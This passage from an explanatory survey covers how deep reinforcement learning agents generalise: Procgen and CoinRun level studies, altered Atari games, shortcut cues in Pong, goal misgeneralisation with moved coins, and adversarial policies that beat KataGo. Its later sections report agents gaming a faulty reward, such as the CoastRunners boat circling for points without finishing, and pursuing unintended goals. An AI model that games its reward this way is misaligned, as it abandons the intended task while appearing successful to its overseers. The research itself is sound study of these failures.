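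The researchers trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unbounded supply, in which practically every episode was a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the ninth encountered about two million levels in that time. The agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and measured each final score over 10,000 episodes. They ran it with two networks, the small one from the deep Q-network and a deeper one named IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

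| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
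| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both agents solved nearly all of those levels and failed on a third of the new ones. Their success on the other two-thirds partly reflects how easy some levels are. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports an average score of 3.28 for random play in a later version of CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, so random button presses reached the coin about a third of the time. The two versions differ, so the comparison is rough.

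The gap between the small network's success rates on training levels and new levels shrank from 32.7 percentage points with 100 training levels to 1.7 with 16,000. About a third of that change came from worse play on the training levels, where its success fell by 10 points, while its success on new levels rose by 21. The deeper network lost little on its training levels, so its gap narrowed almost entirely because it played new levels better. With 4,000 training levels, its gap was under two points, while the small network's was still almost 12. An even larger version of the deeper network did better, but the researchers saw diminishing returns beyond that size.

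The number of training levels an agent needs before it does as well on new levels varies widely between games. Cobbe and colleagues also generated mazes in which the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and had to remember the rest. An agent trained on 1,000 of these mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the figures were 99% and 87%, and the gap closed completely only when the training set reached 128,000 mazes.

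To find out how common such gaps were, OpenAI researchers built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that includes CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes games about digging for diamonds under falling boulders, opening coloured locks in a maze to steal a gem, and eating smaller fish while avoiding larger ones. All 16 use the same 15 actions and image size, so one training program works for the whole set. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game for 200 million steps. The agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

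Training agents on so many sets of levels takes a lot of computation, so the researchers recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, or 200 at an easier setting. With 500 levels, agents in most games did much better on the training levels than on the test levels. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both.

### Fixed sequences and rising training scores

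Most commercial games present their levels in a fixed order, and Cobbe and colleagues imitated this with Procgen. Every episode began on the same first level, the agent advanced when it succeeded, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Their training scores rose as if they were learning to play, but collapsed when the researchers put the levels in random order. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". Agents train on Atari games in a similarly fixed order, with the second stage always following the first.

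More varied training can also improve play on the training levels themselves. A larger set is harder to memorise, and the small network's training scores on CoinRun fell as its set grew. In many Procgen games, however, training scores rose again once the set passed a certain size. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for two billion steps on a harder relative of CoinRun, in which the agent must explore large levels and collect several coins. Agents with 100 training levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 training levels, the averages were 10.4 and 8.9. With 409,600, both were about 15.2, higher than the 100-level agents scored on their own training levels.

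Cobbe and colleagues think that a large set of levels works as an implicit curriculum, because it contains easy levels as well as hard ones. Their Procgen experiments provide some support. In eight of the games, they trained an agent on a single hard level where random play almost never earns a reward. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight games. An agent with thousands of levels can find its first rewards on the easy ones and apply what it learned there to the hard ones. That would help only if what it learned applies to more than one level, so a rising training score is itself a sign of generalisation.

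### Regularisation, altered images and noise

Regularisation is meant to stop a network from fitting its training levels too closely, and it can be used when adding more levels isn't possible. Cobbe and colleagues tested several methods on the deeper network with 500 CoinRun training levels. Without these methods, the network had solved 99.2% of the training levels and 80.3% of new ones. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, both narrowed this gap noticeably. Dropout narrowed it less, even though the agents using it trained for twice as long. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also improved play on new levels, as did data augmentation, which involved covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours.

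Combining L2 regularisation, batch normalisation and data augmentation worked only slightly better than using one of them. The researchers suspected that all three address similar causes of failure, because their benefits should have added up if each had removed a separate cause.

Adding randomness during training helped more than any of these methods. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Both changes improved play on new levels by a similar amount, but these agents learned more slowly and trained for twice as long.

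This result is compatible with the maze study, though the two seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that random starting positions during training slightly improved scores on new mazes, but agents could still memorise mazes with random rewards. Noise makes an agent handle a wider range of situations within each level, and some of what it learns helps on other levels. How much noise helps probably depends on the game, and an experimenter still has to test the agent on new levels to find out whether it has helped.

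### One or two training levels

Many games come with only a few levels and no level generator. The General Video Game AI framework has more than 180 small arcade games, each with at least five levels. Its learning competition gives entrants two levels of each game for training and keeps three hidden. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) report in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* that even the best entries did no better than random play on the hidden levels.

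Balla and colleagues trained three versions of one learning algorithm on one or two levels of four games, for 50 million frames each, and tested them on all five levels. One of the games, Missile Command, has no randomness, and the player protects cities from incoming missiles. Agents trained on its first two levels won at least 98% of their games on those levels, at most 2% on the third and fourth, and 100% on the fifth, which nobody can lose because it has more cities than missiles. Their average win rate of 60% therefore came almost entirely from the two training levels and one level that needed no skill.

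In the framework's version of Zelda, where the player fetches a key while avoiding monsters, no agent won a game on a level it had not trained on. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) had reported similar results. Its agents came close to the maximum score on the one Zelda level they trained on, but often scored lower than random play on the others. Training on four levels instead of one raised the test scores only slightly.

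Seaquest was the exception, because the choice of training levels mattered more than their number. When trained on the first two levels, the basic version of the algorithm won 15% of its games on the fourth level and 10% on the fifth. When trained on the first and fourth levels, it won every game on all five in two of three training runs. Balla and colleagues excluded the third run, in which the agent failed to learn. Divers appear five times as often on the fourth level, so an agent training there soon discovers that bringing four of them to the surface earns 1,000 points.

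They also conclude that randomness in a game helps agents generalise. They compare Missile Command, where the missiles always take the same paths, with Aliens, a version of Space Invaders. Agents trained on the first two levels of Aliens won up to 26% of their games on an unseen level. The comparison cannot establish the conclusion, because the two games differ in many other ways. Zelda's monsters also move at random, but nothing the agents learned in that game carried over to other levels.

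### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, usually with 200 training levels at the easy setting. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) stated that leading algorithms such as PPO had significant performance gaps between training and test levels in all 16 games. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a world model on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each game, then trains agents inside that model and tests them on unseen levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the same split of levels for a form of Q-learning.

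Keshari, an independent researcher, asked in September 2026 what such gaps measure. He trained PPO agents on eight of the games for 8 million steps, about a third of the amount recommended for the easy setting, and compared them with random play on the same levels. His scores show how much a reported gap depends on details of the test, but with so little training they don't indicate what the best current methods can achieve.

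One such detail is how the agent picks its actions. PPO produces a probability for each action, and a tester can either draw an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the digging game, agents that drew their actions averaged 5.93 points on new levels, while random play averaged 1.17. The same agents did worse than random play when they always took the most probable action, averaging 0.60. They may have gotten stuck repeating one failing move when no action was much more probable than the rest, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action worked better, scoring 25.79 points compared with 22.89 for drawing actions. Keshari also examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen studies. Eleven of them tested agents on new levels, all by drawing actions, and in nine the test code did not explicitly choose a method.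 He does not claim that any published figure is wrong.

When the agents sampled their actions, they did clearly better than random play on new levels in five of the eight games. They did worst in Heist, a game of coloured locks, where they scored 2.88 points on new levels and random play scored 3.15. Keshari then extended the Heist training to the recommended 25 million steps. The agents' average on the training levels rose to 6.94, nearly double random play's 3.54 on those levels, but their average on new levels did not improve.

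## Small changes to a game the agent has mastered

Another way to test a trained agent is to change one thing in the game it was trained on, such as the background colour or the height of the paddle. Because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, they can learn more about what the agent relied on from a drop in score than from a failure on a whole new level.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose an experimenter repaints only the background of Breakout. The ball moves as before and the same bricks earn the same points, so the best move in every position stays the same. If an agent's score falls, the agent must have been responding to parts of the picture that don't affect the game. It may still have learned something about balls and paddles but fail to recognise them in the new picture.

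Adding a wall in the middle of the screen changes the layout but not the rules. The agent's old moves may now be wrong, but an agent that knows the transition function could work out new ones. Failure suggests that the agent learned what to do in particular places. The new layout could also be harder, so the experimenter should check how well an agent does when trained on it from the start.

If the ball begins to curve, the game's transition function has changed. Even a player with perfect knowledge of the old rules will make wrong predictions for a while, so a low score at first shows little, and how quickly the player recovers is more informative.

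The last kind of change is to the goal, such as deducting points for blue bricks. As with the new goals for Frostbite, failure counts against an agent only if it had some way to find out about the change. Most experiments with small changes to a game keep the goal the same.

### Changing only the picture

Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored 302 points. They then tested it in one game on each of four versions that differed from the original only in the picture. The agent scored 3 points with a brick-sized rectangle added in a fixed place, 0 with a square that jumped between three places, 2 with green lines in the background, and 0 with diagonal lines on the left side.

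Further training on the altered game (fine-tuning) did not solve the problem. The researchers tried several forms of it, for 60 million frames each, and the best took as long as training a new network from scratch. With the added rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while networks that had already mastered Breakout struggled to pass 200.

Gamrian and Goldberg then left the agent unchanged and trained a second network to redraw each altered screen as an ordinary Breakout screen. This network learned from about 100,000 frames of the altered game, collected by an untrained agent. The researchers used game scores to choose the best version of the network, so the altered games did supply some feedback. Playing from the redrawn screens, the original agent scored 362, 300, 300 and 338 points. Its policy was therefore still good, and it had failed because it didn't recognise the situation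 on the altered screens. But the recovery doesn't show that the agent understood Breakout, because a lookup table of good moves for ordinary screens would also have worked on the redrawn screens.

The method worked less well in Road Fighter, a driving game whose levels differ in their scenery and the shape of the road. An agent that scored over 10,000 points on the first level scored 0 on each of the other three. With redrawn screens, it scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050 on those levels. The redrawing caused some of the remaining loss because it turned colourful bonus cars red, so the agent avoided them instead of collecting them.

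To find out which visual changes do the most damage, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a simple platform game that can vary one visual factor at a time. They also give a formal reason why any loss must come from the agent's response to the picture. Let π(a | o) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it sees picture *o*, and let O(o | s) be the probability that the game draws picture *o* in state *s*. The agent's behaviour in that state is then

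π(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) × O(o | s)

where the sum runs over all pictures. Suppose the agent stands before an obstacle and jumps with probability 0.95 when the background is black, but 0.3 when it is purple. The obstacle is the same in both cases, so repainting the background has the same effect as replacing the agent's policy with one that jumps less often. The difference in score is exactly the difference between those two policies in an unchanged game.

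The researchers trained PPO agents on 34 pairs of settings, ten times each, and tested them on both settings in each pair. An agent succeeded if it covered 490 units of a course of about 500. The table gives average success rates based on the best result from each training run, so they somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

| What changed in the picture | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
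| Appearance of the agent's character | 76% | 60% |
| Extra figures on the screen | 81% | 56% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Colour of the level's layout | 86% | 32% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Replacing a black background with a purple one cut the success rate by 92%, but agents trained with three background images succeeded just as often with a fourth. Under the filters, agents still covered 88% of their usual distance, so they mostly kept running but failed to finish.

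Cherepanov and colleagues also tried a policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump. It succeeded 59% of the time, more often than trained agents did with a filtered screen, but its return was very poor because every jump loses points.

The researchers did not test people, and some of the changes might make a person fail too. Adding seven shapes identical to the agent's character cut success by 92%. These agents see a single frame at a time and have no memory, so they cannot move and watch which shape responds. The result with the purple background is better evidence of a weakness in the agent, because the background hides nothing the agent needs to see.

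### Moving the paddle, the wall and the enemies

Changes to the layout test whether an agent can use its knowledge in new positions. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tests its own method, the Schema Network, against A3C on altered versions of Breakout. A3C is a deep reinforcement learning method that trains several copies of an agent in parallel. The Schema Network learns rules of the form "if these objects are next to each other and the agent takes this action, then this will happen". Several rules can predict the same event, so the network can represent different causes of an event such as a change in the ball's position. It chooses moves by picking a reward that looks reachable and working backwards to the actions that would produce it.

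Neither method was trained further on the altered versions. The researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, put a wall in the middle of the screen, replaced the bricks with one group that reappeared in random places, or removed the bricks and launched three balls for the agent to keep in play.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, average score | Schema Network, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle moved up | 0.60 | 41.42 |
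| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 35.22 |
| Moving group of bricks | 6.83 | 21.38 |
| Juggling three balls | −39.35 | −0.11 |

The researchers also tested whether the agents had learned what caused their rewards. During training, bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one, in random arrangements. The researchers then put the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.77 points, while A3C did not favour either side and averaged −3.80.

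This study supports the claim that learned rules can carry over to a new layout better than the claim that small changes defeat an agent that has mastered the game. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on standard Breakout, and they trained it for only 200,000 frames, less than 0.5% of the number Gamrian and Goldberg used. Its low scores may partly reflect generally weak play. The Schema Network also received a list of objects instead of raw pixels. When A3C received similar information, its score with the raised paddle rose only to 11.10, so the list alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers write that people have no trouble with such variations, but they did not test this.

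Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that had trained until their scores levelled off. Their game was Amidar, in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points for each line segment on the first crossing, and loses on touching one of five enemies. They sort the game's states into three groups:

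- On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the start of the game.
- Off-policy states are those it could reach by playing differently, but does not reach by following its policy.
- Unreachable states obey the rules, but no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to them. A board with one segment already filled in before anyone has moved is an example.

Ordinary testing covers only on-policy states, which the agent reaches by following its learned policy. Off-policy states are a harder test, but the agent may have passed through them while exploring. Witty and colleagues consider unreachable states the strictest test because the agent cannot have encountered them before.

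The off-policy states came from making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or from having it take over partway through a game started by a person or another agent. The unreachable states came from an editable copy of Amidar built for the study. The edits included removing enemies, shifting one enemy along its path, adding a segment, filling in up to four segments, and starting the player somewhere else.

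Filling in one segment brings the player closer to finishing the board, but in one example it cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. After changes to the filled segments or the starting position, agents mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segment. Their estimates of future reward had small errors balanced around zero in the normal game, but were too high in off-policy and unreachable states.

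Those boards were not especially difficult. Agents trained on boards with filled segments reached 77% of the normal score, and agents trained with random starting places reached 90%. The result for removed enemies is less clear, since even agents trained under that condition reached only 14%. More varied experience helped the original agents. Those that began every training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much as the standard agent in all the unreachable conditions.

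### Atari's own game modes

An experimenter who designs a change may pick one that happens to break the agent. Many Atari games avoid this problem because their makers built in alternative modes and difficulty settings for human players. The Arcade Learning Environment supports 414 combinations of mode and difficulty across 48 games. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained a deep Q-network on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it in other modes. For comparison, they trained new agents on those modes for the same number of frames and also measured the score from repeating the single best action throughout.

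| Game and change | Default mode | New mode, no further training | New agent trained on the new mode | Best single action in the new mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some vehicles change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Hero, game starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
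| Space Invaders, shields move sideways | 699 | 259 | 754 | 193 |
| Space Invaders, aliens invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 | 175 |

New agents did slightly better with the moving shields than in the default mode, so the change did not make the game harder to learn, but the original agent lost almost two-thirds of its score. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the trained agent did worse with faster vehicles than an agent that repeats a single action. Performance fell least in Breakout, perhaps because a player can keep the ball in play without seeing the bricks.

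Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. At first, its scores in the modes with faster vehicles rose along with its score in the default mode. Later, those scores fell while the default score kept rising, which suggests that the agent was replacing general habits with ones that suited only the default traffic.

Earlier training helped more here than in Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout. After another 50 million frames on the faster traffic, the trained network scored 22.5 points, compared with 7.5 for a new network after 100 million. The researchers suspect that the trained network found the rare rewards sooner because it already tended to go up. In Hero, the same procedure gave 497 points, less than the 1,425 of a new agent. Starting from a network trained with dropout and L2 regularisation raised the scores to 25.4 on the faster traffic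 and 4,105 in Hero. How much an agent can reuse therefore depends on the game and on how it was first trained.

### Making the game easier

Faster traffic and invisible aliens might lower a person's score too. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a collection of altered Atari games that allows a cleaner test, because many of the changes make a game easier. The games' source code is not public, so the collection makes its changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, one change stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother climbs to her joey, changes can remove the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. Another change shifts the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels, which players often don't notice.

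*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that every type of agent lost a significant part of its score across about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames per game. The researchers also recruited roughly 130 people online, without selecting for skill at games, and assigned each person one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, each person played the original game for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

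People scored higher on 13 of the 15 altered games, and drastically higher on 11 of them. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added constant police pursuit and larger rewards, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. The researchers suggest that players were tired, or had settled on a safe route that the new maze lacked. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, agents lost more than people did. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost over half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more.

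The researchers picked the 15 games because most agents did badly on the altered versions and they expected people to do well, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary simplification would hurt an agent. An agent's score can also fall a lot and still be high. Averaged over the wider set of variations, IMPALA still played better than the human experts on record.

### Is a changed game a different task?

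A defender of these agents can object that a changed game is a different task. Training rewarded the agent for scoring well in one game with fixed graphics and rules, which it did. Nothing in that training distinguished "move up when the lane is clear" from "move up when the screen looks like this", so it is unfair to fault the agent for learning the second.

The objection is sound for many changes to the dynamics or the goal. Witty and colleagues themselves treat a new transition function as a separate problem of transferring knowledge to a new task. The objection is weaker for a repainted background or a filled segment, since the rules and rewards are unchanged. Anyone who accepts it also can't infer understanding from a high score, because the agent could have earned that score without learning how the game works.

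A change that makes a game easier should not hurt a player that knows why its moves work. In Freeway, a player that crosses the road by moving into clear spaces can use the same strategy when the cars stand still, and it will work at least as well. If the player's score falls, something other than clear spaces must have been guiding its moves. Some Pong agents, for example, follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

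This reply depends on the player still being able to see what matters, and Gamrian and Goldberg's redrawn screens show that a sound policy can fail because the agent misreads the picture. The 2025 study is evidence that misreading is not the whole explanation. It included agents that receive the objects on the screen and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores considerably. One type, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

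A player might also understand the old rules but fail to notice that they have changed. Someone who knows that cars move may wait for a parked car to pass. A person soon stops waiting, but the agents could not learn from the delay because the researchers tested them without further training. The comparison therefore favoured people, who could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game. Giving the agents the same time would probably not have closed the gap. They would have played only 54,000 frames, and Gamrian and Goldberg's agents needed tens of millions of frames to relearn Breakout after a rectangle appeared in the background.

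## Shortcuts, wrong goals and beatable experts

When a small change ruins an agent's score, it shows that the agent relied on something the change disturbed, but often not what that was. In a few games, researchers have traced the failure further. Some agents chose their moves using a misleading cue. Others played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, misjudged positions that an amateur handles easily. These faults need different tests and repairs, so it helps to distinguish them.

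### The paddle and the ball

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the ball gets past the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built agents whose reasoning a person can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and uses those relations to choose its action. After training, the researchers converted the small network that chooses the action into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

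The tree for Pong used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The agent still won by 17.2 points on average, compared with 14.6 for the human reference player. The researchers then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of that paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%.

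A rough calculation shows how good a guide the opponent's paddle is. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a field 156 pixels high, its height has a standard deviation of about 45 pixels. The typical error in guessing that height from the opponent's paddle is then

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels high, so it can be about 8 pixels off centre and still hit the ball. Training therefore gave the agent little reason to track the ball rather than the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue.

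The opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a feature that predicts success in training but does not cause it. To confirm that the agents depended on it, Delfosse and colleagues used an altered Pong from the HackAtari collection with an invisible opponent. Agents trained on the ordinary game fell to the level of random play, as did conventional deep networks that learn from pixels. But when the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects before training, the agents learned to play both versions, so a player does not need to see the opponent's paddle.

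The tree shows directly which cue the readable agents use. The evidence that the pixel networks rely on it is weaker, because removing a paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity alone made Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent fail. Importance maps, a common inspection tool that highlights the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, did not reveal a problem with these networks. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays Pong properly.

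### The moved coin

The Pong agents could no longer play once the cue was gone. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue an unintended goal. Its main example is CoinRun, the platform game in which Cobbe and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every level and made it the only source of reward. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, far more than they needed to do well on new levels of the same kind.

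For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. Training on more levels of that kind improves an agent's jumping and dodging but does not determine which of the two goals it learns.

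The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a player running to the right often hits the coin by accident. A baseline agent, included to check for this, got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have influenced them slightly.

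A small change to the training levels largely solved the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin placed randomly in only the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins everywhere else.

The problem was harder to fix in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner during training. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led them to the cheese.

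The CoinRun agents' behaviour fit both "run right" and "go to the end wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable to test which goal the agents had learned. Agents reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "run right". But PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no significant difference to these estimates. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin from the one learned by the network that chose the agents' actions.

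A substitute goal can also be something the agent needs, up to a point. In a game of keys and chests, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in their inventory at the top of the screen.

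### Whether the agents have goals at all

One could object that a network which presses "right" has no goal, only a habit. Langosco and colleagues offer a definition that doesn't depend on what the network is like inside. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing some reward R, or it is a "device" d that follows fixed responses without aiming at anything:

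p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × p(d)

The sums run over all rewards and devices under consideration. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is larger than p_device.

The researchers tested this on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave the goal-seeking explanation a probability of 99.99% for paths that led directly to the goal's old position, and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. They constructed these paths by hand, so the test supports the definition but provides no evidence about trained networks. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

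By this definition, the Pong agents with an invisible opponent are a different case, because they play no better than chance and so no longer behave competently. Delfosse and colleagues nevertheless describe them as having a misaligned goal.

The definition also requires someone to say what the intended goal was. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A person with the same experience would not know which to pick either, so calling the choice a mistake would require more information. The result mainly shows that these networks generalise by colour more than by shape.

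### A reward for the wrong thing

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right, but the reward itself can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. DeepMind (2020) explains that this reward made it optimal to circle and hit the same green blocks repeatedly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, the agent scored on average 20% more points than human players without achieving the game's main goal.

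An example shows why circling scores more than finishing. Suppose finishing earns 100 points and ends the race, the blocks on the way are worth another 100, and each circle through three reappearing blocks earns 30. A boat that finishes gets 200 points, while a boat that circles seven times has 210 and can keep circling.

One remedy is to pay for progress and charge the same amount for losing it. The extra reward for a move from state *s* to state *s′* is then

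γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ measures how far along the course the boat is. Without discounting (γ = 1), these rewards cancel out over any circle that ends where it began, so circling earns nothing. DeepMind notes that rewards without this form can change which policy is best.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how well the agent scores on its training reward. An agent with a badly specified reward scores highly, while the CoinRun agent scores poorly. The boat agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it failed to understand the game. It may have learned very well how the boat and the blocks behave, and it did what the score rewarded. More varied courses would not have helped it the way randomly placed coins helped the CoinRun agent, because circling would still have earned points on any course with such blocks.

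Correcting a reward can introduce a new error. Delfosse and colleagues wanted an agent in the game Skiing to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between them. They had to add another reward, for speed, to get the agent down the slope.

OpenAI's post, which the AI Incident Database reprints in part, suggests that a small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. It also suggests training on many similar games, so that an agent could infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. This is closer to what people do, since they already know this about races when they start playing. The post acknowledges that the agent's inference could also be wrong.

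### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo learned Go by self-play, using a network and search like AlphaZero's. In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group, removing it from the board, by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, and much of the game depends on judging which groups are alive.

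Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, in which KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

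The attacker played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group, which the attacker then captured. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

People can use the same strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

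### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as starting points for some of its practice games, 0.08% at first. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often the ring strategy won after the attacker had trained against each version.

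| Version of the program | Continuations examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
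| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates don't form a clear trend, because the attackers also differed in design and amount of training. The repairs made the program harder to beat, particularly when it searched more. But each repaired version still lost to a new attacker, and the one that beat the May 2024 version had used only 9% as much computation as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which the December 2023 version gave away two stones for no benefit and lost 91% of its games at a lower search setting. The May 2024 network is the newest one tested, so these results don't show how later versions of KataGo would do.

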